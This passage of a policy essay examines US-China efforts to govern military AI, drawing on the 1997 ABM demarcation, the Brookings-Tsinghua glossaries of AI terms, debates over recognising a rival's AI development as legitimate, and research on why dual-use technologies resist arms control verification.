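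The two governments negotiated over the answer for nearly four years. On 26 September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements. A system whose interceptors flew at no more than 3 kilometres per second was legal, provided that nobody tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Systems with faster interceptors had to respect the same limits on targets, but the parties couldn't agree that such systems were legal in general, and each government would judge the legality of its own. The parties also banned space-based theatre interceptors.

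The two limits on targets are nearly the same limit. If air resistance is ignored, the lowest speed v that will carry a warhead a distance d over the Earth's surface is given by

v² = vₑ² × s / (1 + s), where s = sin(d / 2R).

Here vₑ is the Earth's escape speed, 11.2 kilometres per second, R is its radius, 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. A missile needs a speed of about 5.2 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres, and about 7.2 to travel an intercontinental range of 10,000 kilometres. The negotiators had therefore placed the line in a real gap between the missiles that worried theatre commanders and most of those in the strategic arsenals.

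This rule was very clear. Both sides could read a speed in the same way, track test targets by radar, and take complaints to a commission. It still never took effect. Russia's parliament approved the statements in 2000, but President Clinton didn't send them to the Senate, whose Republican leaders opposed them. By then many in Washington wanted to defend the whole country against a few missiles from a state such as North Korea, which the treaty prohibited. A clearer line between theatre and strategic defence didn't help people who wanted strategic defence. President Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left in June 2002.

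The technology also advanced. In November 2020 the US Navy used an SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor designed for shorter-range threats, to destroy a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile. The line limited only tests, but a system's capability depends on its radars and software as well as its speed. A threshold on one easily measured quantity tends to become less effective as engineers improve other parts of the system.

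### Two glossaries of AI terms

American and Chinese officials have had no commission for AI. They held their first formal talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. In *From Geneva* (2026), published by the American research institution Brookings, Ryan Hass, a former White House official who directs its China centre, called the talks "shambolic" because each side arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

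In October 2019, Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track II dialogue, one between experts who don't represent their governments. The participants soon found that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, but were encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had managed to publish a joint glossary of nuclear terms. Xiao Qian, a Chinese participant from the beginning, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the glossary had taken ten years of difficult discussions.

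The AI experts chose an easier form and wrote two glossaries side by side, one American and one Chinese. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that for the first six terms they compared official definitions without trying to write a shared one. Dong Ting, a researcher at CISS, defended this method in the Brookings discussion, saying it shows why the two sides define things differently. Allies can go further, as experts from the European Union and the United States did when they wrote a single list. The second edition of that list, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, added 13 terms and amended 24.

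The first full versions appeared in August 2024. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) covers 26 terms, mostly about weapons, platforms, command and human control. Many entries differ only in wording, but those on autonomous weapons differ in substance. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the Americans define these weapons as the Pentagon does, as systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, even if an operator can override them. The Chinese experts follow their government in dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five traits: it is lethal, it acts without any human control throughout its mission, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways people cannot predict.

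A drone that picks its own targets but that an operator can call off is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. But it lacks some of the five traits China uses to define unacceptable autonomous weapons, so Beijing could support a ban on such weapons and still build it. A ban on those terms would forbid very little, because few armies want a weapon they can't switch off.

The American and Chinese entries for "meaningful human control" also differ. The American entry requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, be properly trained, and use a properly tested weapon. The Chinese entry first notes that this is not an official military term, then describes people confirming the machine's work at critical points, such as target verification and the moment before a strike. A soldier who approves each target in two seconds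 might meet the Chinese definition but not the American one. The Pentagon doesn't use the phrase as its standard either. Its directive on autonomous weapons refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves commanders at least as much discretion.

In February 2025 the two teams moved on to risk. They proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American team defined a catastrophic risk as one of permanently harming at least 20% of a nation's people, or of making half its infrastructure or habitable land unusable, and an existential risk as the same on a world scale. These thresholds are precise, but they measure the size of a disaster, so an engineer can't use them to tell whether a particular model is dangerous. Many researchers also keep the word "existential" for human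 extinction or something close to it.

The experts next defined "loss of control", and their definitions, completed around the turn of 2026, differ more than they first appear to. The Americans define it as a situation in which humans can't direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition and built one from policy documents. Under that definition, control is lost when the system fails to operate as people intended, or when people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. The first condition could cover an ordinary malfunction. The Chinese entry also includes losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as when terrorists get it from a model, which Americans would normally call misuse. If the two governments promised to notify each other of every loss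 of control, they would be promising to report different events.

Some of these gaps reflect different interests as well as different vocabulary. A 2025 essay from Tsinghua CISS argues that the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" favours American companies by presenting them as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The experts also disagreed about artificial general intelligence, a term missing from the American glossary and the 2024 Chinese one. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, doubted that current methods would lead to it, although Xiao Qian added that Chinese scientists disagree among themselves.

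The dialogue had more success with a narrower question. Its members agreed that humans must keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should control that decision. The declaration includes no means of checking compliance, but a launch order is much easier to define than an advantage. The principle is harder to apply earlier in the process, where AI might filter warnings or recommend a response. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao says he thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two sides to break those systems into steps and agree where the red lines fall. Extending the principle to other strategic weapons, he says, would first require defining which ones count.

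The experts have also used a method similar to the navies' annual review. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, gave both teams scenarios about accidents with military AI, written so that nobody could tell which country was at fault. This let the teams discuss how a concept applied to a case before either government had a reason to defend itself. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao recommends more of these exercises, along with talks on terminology, before any sweeping agreement.

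Nearly all of this work concerns weapons and accidents. Neither the American glossary nor the 2024 Chinese one has an entry for distillation, so when the two governments began accusing each other over it in 2026, their experts had no pair of definitions to offer them.

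## What would it mean to recognise another state's AI development as legitimate?

American and Soviet captains could follow the same rules at sea without agreeing whose fleet had a right to be there, but Xu's second principle, mutual recognition of legitimate development, requires that kind of agreement. Legitimate development is technological work that rivals agree not to treat as a threat or penalise. Recognising it can mean accepting the rival's government as permanent, accepting its right to develop AI, accepting that it may draw level or take the lead, or accepting its safety tests and standards as valid.

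Suppose a Chinese company builds a data centre that draws a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and fills it with several hundred thousand chips to train its next frontier model. American officials can see the building in satellite images but can't see what the chips are doing. The kind of recognition their government has granted determines how much they would have to tolerate. The same applies to Chinese officials and data centres in Texas.

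### Four kinds of recognition

Accepting the government as permanent would require the least of Washington. It would have to negotiate with the Communist Party on the assumption that the party will still be in power in twenty years, and give up hope of bringing it down by crippling the industry behind the data centre. It could still refuse to sell the company any chips. The United States recognised the Soviet government in 1933, but from 1949 it ran an embargo on advanced technology for the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee of Western governments. The embargo was still in force when Nixon signed the Basic Principles.

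If Washington accepted China's right to develop AI, the size of a Chinese data centre would no longer be grounds for sabotaging it or sanctioning its owner. American officials could still act on evidence of something else, such as smuggled chips or work on biological weapons. Xu's phrase comes closest to this meaning.

Accepting that China may overtake the United States would be much harder for an American government. If the data centre produced a better model than any American one, officials would have to treat that as an ordinary defeat. They could try to win back the lead with better research or larger data centres, but they couldn't restrict the company simply to keep it behind. A government might sincerely accept a rival's right to develop AI and still refuse to accept being overtaken.

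Mutual recognition is also a technical term in trade law, where it means that governments accept each other's test results so that a manufacturer needn't repeat the tests in every country. Usually a laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules. In a stronger version, the importing country accepts the exporting country's own rules as good enough. American companies could then buy the model trained in the data centre without any American test, once Chinese testers had passed it.

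Rival states can recognise each other's work in some fields. Under a 2005 aviation agreement, American and Chinese regulators accept parts of each other's work in certifying aircraft, but each still makes its own judgments. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, China grounded the model in March 2019, two days before the United States did, and took a year longer to clear it. Recognition would be harder for AI, because the two countries don't test for the same things. China's 2024 test requirements for chatbots begin with content that violates "core socialist values", so a Chinese certificate would partly cover a requirement that American buyers don't have.

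Each kind of recognition, granted alone, would forbid different American responses to the data centre.

| American response | Permanent government | Right to develop | Possible parity | Valid tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a larger one | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Sanctioning the industry to weaken the Communist Party | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Allows it |
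| Sabotaging the data centre because of its size | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Refusing to sell it chips that the army might use | Allows it | Unclear | Unclear | Allows it |
| Refusing to sell it chips so that its models stay behind | Allows it | Unclear | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Testing its models again before Americans may buy them | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |

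The two refusals to sell chips differ only in motive, and they look the same to the Chinese government. Much of the dispute over recognition is about these two cases.

### What Beijing asks for

China's government argued in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023) that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The words "social system" make acceptance of one-party rule part of that right. The ministry also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls.

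This is mostly a demand that others leave China alone, but the ministry also called on countries to share AI knowledge and release the technology on open-source terms, which would oblige them to help. In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted a similar idea in its Declaration on the Right to Development, which gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. The United States cast the only vote against the declaration.

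The ministry attached some duties to the right. It asked all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible about military AI, and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It did not explain how to judge whether a country was being prudent.

The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which came out of the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, is more practical and doesn't mention equal rights. It calls on governments to remove technology barriers, build data centres and help poorer countries gain real access to AI. One of its appeals for openness covers only "non-sensitive technology resources", which implies that a state may keep some technology to itself. American officials could accept that wording, since the plan doesn't specify which technology is sensitive or who decides.

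The plan also mentions mutual recognition, but only in the trade-law sense. In a paragraph on helping developing countries, it proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". A commentary in China Daily called this standards recognition, which would be a stronger form of recognition. Xiao Junyong (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, separates the two senses of recognition more carefully than Xu does. Xiao, a law professor in Beijing writing just after President Trump's state visit to China in May, wanted regular talks on recognising each other's standards and, separately, for each country to respect the other's "sovereignty and development path".

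President Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the Shanghai conference in July, didn't use the phrase "equal rights" either. He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Just before this, he called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and he ended by urging governments to keep improving their safeguards against losing that control. He therefore accepts that AI can be dangerous but warns foreign governments not to use the danger as a pretext. Neither he nor the ministry explained how to tell a proper security concern from an overstretched one, and the American case depends on that distinction.

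### What Washington refuses

American officials rarely speak of a right to develop AI. They start from the fact that AI is a dual-use technology, which also improves weapons, intelligence work and military planning. A company that sells chips to the Chinese data centre can't see what they are used for after delivery. Since no state has to arm its rival, nobody else has to equip the data centre, even if China has every right to build it.

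Much of the best evidence on how the United States and China see this contest comes from *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025), a RAND report that summarises papers commissioned from American and Chinese scholars. RAND promoted the report in its newsletter, *How to Stabilize the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), on 16 October, and later withdrew it "for further review", the only explanation on its page for the report. The findings are therefore best taken as the views of the people who wrote it, without RAND's backing.

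In the American paper on technology, Michael Mazarr and Gregory Fauerbach report that US officials see technological leadership as central to prosperity, military power and global influence, and increasingly as necessary to preserve liberal democracy. These officials attribute much of China's progress to subsidies, forced technology transfer and theft. On that view, equal rights would reward China for breaking the rules.

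The military argument is a good reason to reject a duty to supply, but it doesn't justify holding China back in general, because it would apply equally to steel and electricity, which also strengthen armies. Washington would have to show which uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify a refusal, and Mazarr and Fauerbach found that it hadn't set such limits. Neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had specified how large a lead the United States needed or how long it should last. Mazarr and Fauerbach warned that the contest could become unbounded without an acceptable end point, and Beijing sees the effort to prevent parity as an existential threat.

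Lu Chuanying, who wrote the Chinese paper, described China's policy as largely a reaction to American pressure. He says China once preferred to join global innovation networks, and turned to self-reliance after the sanctions on Huawei and the restrictions that followed. He calls the result "suboptimal substitution", meaning second-best domestic products that keep the country running under an embargo. Lu has an interest in presenting China as the injured party, but his account also suggests a practical limit on refusal, since a data centre owner who can't buy American chips becomes a guaranteed customer for Chinese ones.

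Washington does share AI with countries it trusts. The export drive in the AI Action Plan offers other nations packages of American hardware, software and standards, according to *AI View* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Under this policy, the United States decides which partners get access, and a country that loses its trust cannot claim access as a right.

### Does accepting a rival's legitimacy make a rivalry safer?

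*Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries* (Mazarr, Charap and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study for the US Army, examined what keeps these rivalries from turning into wars. It lists 21 factors: eight policies that governments choose, eight circumstances and five perceptions. One of the policies is accepting the other side's legitimacy. The study's statistical analysis of rivalries since 1816 found no factor that reliably predicted war, so the evidence for this policy comes from a handful of historical cases.

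The historical evidence is mixed. In the rivalry between Britain and Germany from 1871 to 1913, changes in stability had no clear link to whether each country regarded the other as legitimate. Stability changed with each country's fear that its rival could threaten its existence and meant to do so. In the Cold War too, the most destabilising factor was one side's belief that the other was determined to undermine its security. These findings support the least demanding kind of recognition, in which a government convinces its rival that it isn't seeking the rival's destruction. They give less reason to expect respectful language to help much.

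Status had a stronger effect between China and the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders resented being the junior partner, and the researchers found that this resentment was the largest source of instability in the rivalry. The rivalry calmed down only after several decades, when China had become the stronger of the two. This seems to count against the hope that equal standing would satisfy a rising power, although the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to know how much status alone contributed to the calm. Britain's relatively peaceful acceptance of American power by 1905 might have been more encouraging. The researchers also studied that case, but left it out of the final comparison because its features were too unusual to yield general lessons.

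Mazarr and colleagues judged that, as of 2019, the American and Chinese governments had often acknowledged each other as great powers, but people in both countries had begun to ask whether the international system could work with the other country governed as it was. They recommended offering rivals more status in return for arrangements that served American interests. They added that their method couldn't prove which factors cause stability.

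The withdrawn 2025 report went further, making mutual acceptance of "essential political legitimacy" one of six conditions for a stable rivalry. It advised Washington to reject the idea of absolute victory and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. Mazarr and colleagues expected no quick change in Chinese suspicions, and claimed only that such statements would improve the atmosphere. Some people online took the report as a sign that American thinking about China had changed fundamentally. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) disagreed, and the report's text supports the commentary, since the researchers also accused China of predatory behaviour and urged Washington to keep competing.

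Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, takes the opposite view, that persistent efforts at dialogue encourage Xi's "appetite for conquest". Mazarr and colleagues answer that the United States pursued détente with the Soviet Union while standing firm on its vital interests, and that détente probably hastened the Soviet crisis. That may reassure Gallagher, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American recognition is a slower way for the United States to win. The researchers did say, however, that China's collapse was exceedingly unlikely and shouldn't be the basis of American strategy.

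Americans have a similar reason to doubt Chinese acceptance. War on the Rocks reports that a think tank belonging to China's Ministry of State Security has described the rivalry as a "strategic stalemate". In Mao's 1938 lectures on protracted war, stalemate is the middle stage, followed by a counter-offensive. A Chinese government that thought in those terms could accept the United States for years, but not permanently. Temporary acceptance might still be enough for many practical rules, since Soviet leaders signed and valued arms agreements while expecting capitalism to fall.

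### A duty to share, or only to leave alone?

A useful comparison is the case Nicaragua brought against the United States, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours, armed rebels against its government and cut off trade. The court held that the mining and the support for the rebels broke general international law. It did not find that the embargo broke the general rule against intervention, because a state needn't keep trading with another unless it has promised to. The embargo was unlawful only because the United States had made such a promise in a 1956 treaty with Nicaragua.

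By the same reasoning, planting malware in the Chinese data centre would be wrong in itself, but refusing to sell it chips would not. A state that wants a right to supplies has to obtain a promise, as countries without nuclear weapons did for peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China and the United States made each other a relevant promise when they joined the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally forbid export bans but make an exception for security. When China challenged the American chip controls there in December 2022, the US government replied that the organisation was the wrong place to judge national security questions. If each government alone decides what its security requires, the promise does not bind either of them.

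The most defensible version of Xu's principle is therefore a promise not to sabotage a rival's AI development or punish a company merely for succeeding at it, with no duty to share. Beijing can reply that refusing to sell amounts to punishment when one country and its allies control the supply of something essential, and it has a point about the effect on the data centre. But the buyer can look elsewhere or build its own, and the seller can change its mind, whereas sabotage destroys what the rival already has.

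Some measures fall between refusing to trade and punishing, because they stop other willing sellers from trading. American chip rules cover goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so a Taiwanese or Dutch firm may be unable to sell to the data centre even if its own government would let it. If Washington wanted to recognise China's right to develop AI and keep such rules, it would need to tie each one to a named military use and drop it when that use no longer depended on the chips.

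The withdrawn RAND report sketches a bargain of roughly this kind. Washington would pledge that it wasn't trying to slow China's general economic development, and both sides would limit restrictions on sharing technology to the most essential fields. Each would warn that interfering with its laboratories, data centres or chip factories, or stealing the parameters of its companies' AI models, would bring an immediate and proportional response. Recognition would then protect each country's laboratories and data centres from the other's hackers.

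Recognising another state's AI development as legitimate would conflict with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the policy of threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects if it seems close to superintelligence. The two could coexist only if the governments agreed on an exception in advance. For example, they might recognise every data centre as legitimate except those where AI systems were designing their own successors without human researchers.

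### Military-civil fusion

The most serious American objection is that China may have no purely civilian AI development to recognise. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi made a national strategy in 2015, the Chinese government tries to move technology, staff and money freely between companies, universities and the armed forces. Xi chairs the commission that directs the policy. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The owner of the data centre might have to let the army use its chips even if it has no interest in weapons.

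The policy's existence doesn't prove that it has succeeded. A government that launches a national campaign to bring its companies and military together presumably thinks they don't cooperate enough. The United States also wants its military to use commercial technology. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If working with the military is enough to make a company's research illegitimate, Beijing needn't recognise the work of these leading American developers as legitimate either.

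The two systems still differ in how far a company can resist the government. An American company can refuse a military contract, criticise it in public and take the government to court. The US government can compel production for national defence, but a company can contest this before independent judges. A Chinese company has much less room to refuse, and outsiders are less likely to learn that anyone asked. Americans therefore have good reason to discount a Chinese company's assurance that its data centre is civilian.

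This doesn't justify refusing all recognition, but recognition would have to depend on the particular work, such as weather forecasting or drug discovery, rather than on who owns the data centre. The withdrawn report proposed talks between officials and outside experts to separate technologies with direct military uses from mainly civilian ones. Such talks could make progress on specialised systems but would struggle with a frontier model, which can help both design a drug and plan an air raid. Because the Chinese ministry has itself called for prudence in military AI, American negotiators could ask Beijing to show what prudence means in practice at a data centre that the army can use.

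### Countries that neither side consults

Suppose the Chinese company builds its data centre in Malaysia instead. Malaysia has a right to develop AI too, but a decision in Washington may determine whether the chips arrive. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, about 120 countries faced limits, and China and other adversaries stayed under an embargo. Poland, Israel and Singapore were surprised to be in the middle group. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main provisions took effect.

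China presents itself as the champion of developing countries. *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* (Lim and Lim, 2026) reports that 29 states founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 of them. He also warned against a "new historical injustice in AI". This help is welcome, but China chooses what to give and to whom, much as the United States does with its export packages. An equal right to develop AI would have to include a right to refuse both countries' offers.

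Recognition between the two great powers could leave other countries worse off. If American and Chinese regulators accepted only each other's safety tests, a developer in Brazil or India might have to send its models abroad for approval before it could sell them widely. Mazarr and colleagues note that any status quo between great powers is really a multilateral arrangement, and therefore harder to negotiate. The difficulty is greatest when a project could cause harm outside its host country. Washington might agree to tolerate the Chinese data centre, and Beijing the ones in Texas, but neither can agree on behalf of a third country that an accident at one of them would also affect.

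## Why is ordinary technical work hard to tell from dangerous work?

An analyst can be fairly sure from satellite pictures what a half-built battleship is for, but pictures of a data centre leave it unclear whether the chips inside are training a shopping assistant or a system for choosing bombing targets. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe asked why this kind of ambiguity has ruined some attempts to limit weapons but caused little trouble for others.

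Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so calling a technology dual-use explains little by itself. Vaynman and Volpe identify two properties that vary between technologies. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It is high when the two versions look different, come from different production lines, operate in different places, and take a long time to convert from one to the other. A battleship meets all these conditions, but a uranium enrichment plant meets almost none, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.

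Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors can learn beyond what they came for. Inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may also see how the country builds its other military drones, along with designs that a commercial competitor would like to copy. Nuclear technology is far more dangerous than drones but also more isolated, so an inspector could know everything about a country's reactors and still know very little about its tanks.

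Low distinguishability therefore means that an agreement needs a lot of monitoring, and high integration means that the monitoring reveals a lot of sensitive information. Governments are in the worst position when a technology has both properties.

### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned this conflict into a bargaining model. One state promises not to build a weapon and another watches it. In each period a secret attempt costs the cheat k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. G is what the weapon would be worth to the cheat, compared with the punishment for getting caught. S is the benefit of the deal to the two sides together, which the watcher can offer as a reward and take away again. With δ as the discount factor, the promise can hold if

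δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward that a cheat should expect to lose, since the watcher withdraws it after detecting the attempt or seeing the finished weapon. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.18 and S = 1, the watcher needs a 50% chance of detecting an attempt when G is 4, and a 75% chance when G is 5. Monitoring therefore has to be closer for weapons that would change the balance of power more.

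Too much monitoring can also make an agreement fail. Inspections teach the inspecting state things that would help it in a war, and past some point it would do better to use that knowledge than to keep the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if detecting violations takes less monitoring than that limit. Inspectors have to look harder to have the same chance of detecting a weapon that resembles civilian equipment, and the limit is lower when the weapon is kept among other secrets.

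Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to restrict battleships without inspections because, as a French official put it, nobody could lay a keel without the world knowing. They could not agree on aircraft. An airliner factory could quickly switch to making bombers, so France insisted on inspections, and Britain refused. A state can refuse inspections to hide weakness as well as cheating, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which one minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

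Allied inspectors in defeated Germany had to decide which machines in some 7,000 factories were for war and which were for general use. Vaynman and Volpe recount in their online appendix that the firm Rhein-Metall still made artillery under cover of railway work. British and French officials thought the inspections worked on the whole, but Germany had no choice about them, and no government would have accepted them voluntarily.

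Careful design can increase the amount of inspection that rival states will accept. In the early 1980s American negotiators wanted to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, until they realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed monitoring a single factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile as it left, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had come to suspect that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide incompetence. In 1987 the two governments signed a treaty abolishing land-based intermediate-range missiles.

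### The record for 24 technologies

To test their theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed character over time, so the list includes 29 episodes, which fall into four zones.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Main obstacle | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | None caused by the technology | 2 | Agreements on both long-range rockets after 1970 and early space weapons |
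| Low | Low | Detecting a breach | 6 | Intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical technology, a narrow ban on using germ weapons, and no agreement on the other three |
| High | High | Protecting secrets | 16 | Some agreement on all 16, though victors imposed three on defeated countries; the rest relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Low | High | Both | 5 | No limits on cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles or modern satellites; a biological weapons treaty without verification |

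Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". They judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, and the other five are neutral.

That score is less impressive than it looks. In the two middle groups the theory predicts difficulty but not necessarily failure, so both the successful nuclear inspections and a failed attempt to freeze missile numbers count as strong support. The theory's boldest prediction is about the dead zone, which has only five episodes. One of them is motor vehicles, for which the data set records no agreement. It records that governments seriously considered agreements on drones, cyber weapons and satellites, but not on motor vehicles, so there may be no agreement simply because nobody wanted one. Rockets and satellites are better evidence, because each moved from one group to another and the outcome of negotiations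 changed at about the same time.

### Rockets and satellites

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 on a modified R-7, its first intercontinental missile. The United States put some of its first astronauts into orbit on converted Atlas missiles. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet launch sites, but its analysts reported that the space and missile programmes shared rockets and launch facilities. When Washington proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it therefore asked to inspect space rocket factories too, and to have observers examine each rocket before launch. Moscow refused, and American officials also had doubts because the inspections might have exposed details of their warheads.

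Military and space rockets then became less alike. Armed forces needed missiles that could survive an attack and fire at short notice, so they put them in underground silos and later on mobile launchers, and increasingly used solid fuel. Space agencies built larger rockets, mostly filled them with liquid fuel on the pad, and waited days for good weather at publicly known sites. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and in 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a freeze on the number of missile launchers.

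Coe and Vaynman instead credit this success to better spy satellites, although Vaynman also co-wrote the other study. The two explanations are hard to separate, because Washington needed satellites to see the silos. But satellites had already found the Soviet launch sites by 1962 without making the sites' purpose clear, so the change in the rockets probably mattered as well. By 1972 the Soviet Union had also overtaken the United States in missile launchers, so a freeze would no longer lock in an American lead.

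The difference between space rockets and missiles may not last. China and Iran have used mobile launchers for space rockets, and in 2022 Iran tested a satellite rocket that burned solid fuel. An observer who relied on the clues of the 1970s could mistake one of these rockets for a missile, or the reverse.

Satellites in the 1960s were easier to tell apart because each could do only a few things, and their orbits often showed what they were for. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst showed that anyone interested could usually identify a Soviet satellite from its published orbit and its radio signals. The superpowers had signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and includes no inspections. American officials were confident of spotting a large breach. They also thought that missiles on the ground were a better way to deliver warheads, which made the ban easier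 to accept.

In the 1970s engineers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre up to one another and dock. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the Carter administration opened talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans regarded it as a civilian vehicle and refused, but they struggled to devise a way for Moscow to verify that it was one. The talks had stalled by mid-1979. That June the same two governments signed SALT II, a treaty further limiting missiles, so bad relations alone don't explain the failure.

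Armies and companies also came to depend on satellites for tasks such as aiming weapons and managing shipping. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft could pose "an unacceptable risk" to American secrets and might harm civilian uses of space. This argument suited the administration, which was developing an anti-satellite weapon itself and tested one successfully the following year. The view of Carter's officials is stronger evidence, because they wanted a ban on such weapons and still concluded in 1977 that verifying one would be "extremely difficult".

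### Does AI belong with satellites?

Vaynman and Volpe think AI belongs in the dead zone for arms control, partly because they expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the software. They also expect soldiers and companies to use AI so widely that letting foreign inspectors examine it would expose much else. They predict that efforts to limit military AI will fail even after everyone understands what it can do. They suggest that states rely on rules of conduct instead, although a state could then respond to a breach only after the damage.

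This conclusion is an inference, because AI isn't one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe included only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out components such as microprocessors and enabling technologies such as electricity, and they expect AI to play much the same role as electricity. Their appendix gives example ratings for some of the omitted items. They rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as low in distinguishability and high in integration, and no arms control agreement limits either.

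Vaynman and Volpe warn against counting the lack of treaties on computers or engines as evidence for their theory. Rival states had little to gain from jointly restraining these technologies, so including such cases would overstate the effect of the technology. Likewise, if Washington and Beijing have better reasons for restraint over AI than they had over microchips, the absence of a microchip treaty is weak evidence about their chances of agreeing. Cyber weapons are a closer parallel because they are also software and leave little for satellites to photograph, and governments have discussed limits on them without agreeing on any. The main reply to this pessimism is that inspectors could count and monitor chips without examining the models.

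An observer can classify AI work one stage at a time instead of all at once. In *The GPT Dilemma* (GPT here stands for general-purpose technology), Hickey (2024) follows a model from the materials that go into it to the people who use it, and asks how far civilian and military work differ at each of four stages.

Data, algorithms and compute are the inputs to AI, and they are the weakest evidence of what it will be used for. A climate simulation and a war game can run on the same chips. Hickey considers compute the most promising input to monitor, because a large training run needs so much power and cooling that satellites and other sensors might detect it. Detection would show that somebody was training a big model, but not why. Hickey also thought in 2024 that armies would mostly want durable, secure chips instead of the fastest ones, which would help distinguish military from civilian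 work. That difference is a less reliable sign now that the Pentagon buys from the leading frontier developers.

Hickey expects the distinction to fade at the second stage, the finished model's capabilities, as models improve. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield, and one that finds flaws in a browser for its maintainers could find them for a spy. Developers can adapt a general model cheaply through fine-tuning, a short round of further training on specialised data. An inspector could learn a good deal about a developer's purpose from a small fine-tuning set of missile launcher pictures, but almost nothing from terabytes of general internet text.

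The third stage is use, when somebody builds the model into a working system. Hickey rates software as only moderately distinguishable, because a chatbot written for customer service could also run a propaganda campaign. Hardware is much easier to distinguish, since others can observe the range and testing of a drone or a missile battery. Hickey's example is the American Aegis missile-defence system. Its interceptors could do little against Russia's long-range missiles, which helped Washington show that the system was meant to counter Iran. But this evidence has also become weaker, because an Aegis interceptor destroyed a mock intercontinental missile in 2020.

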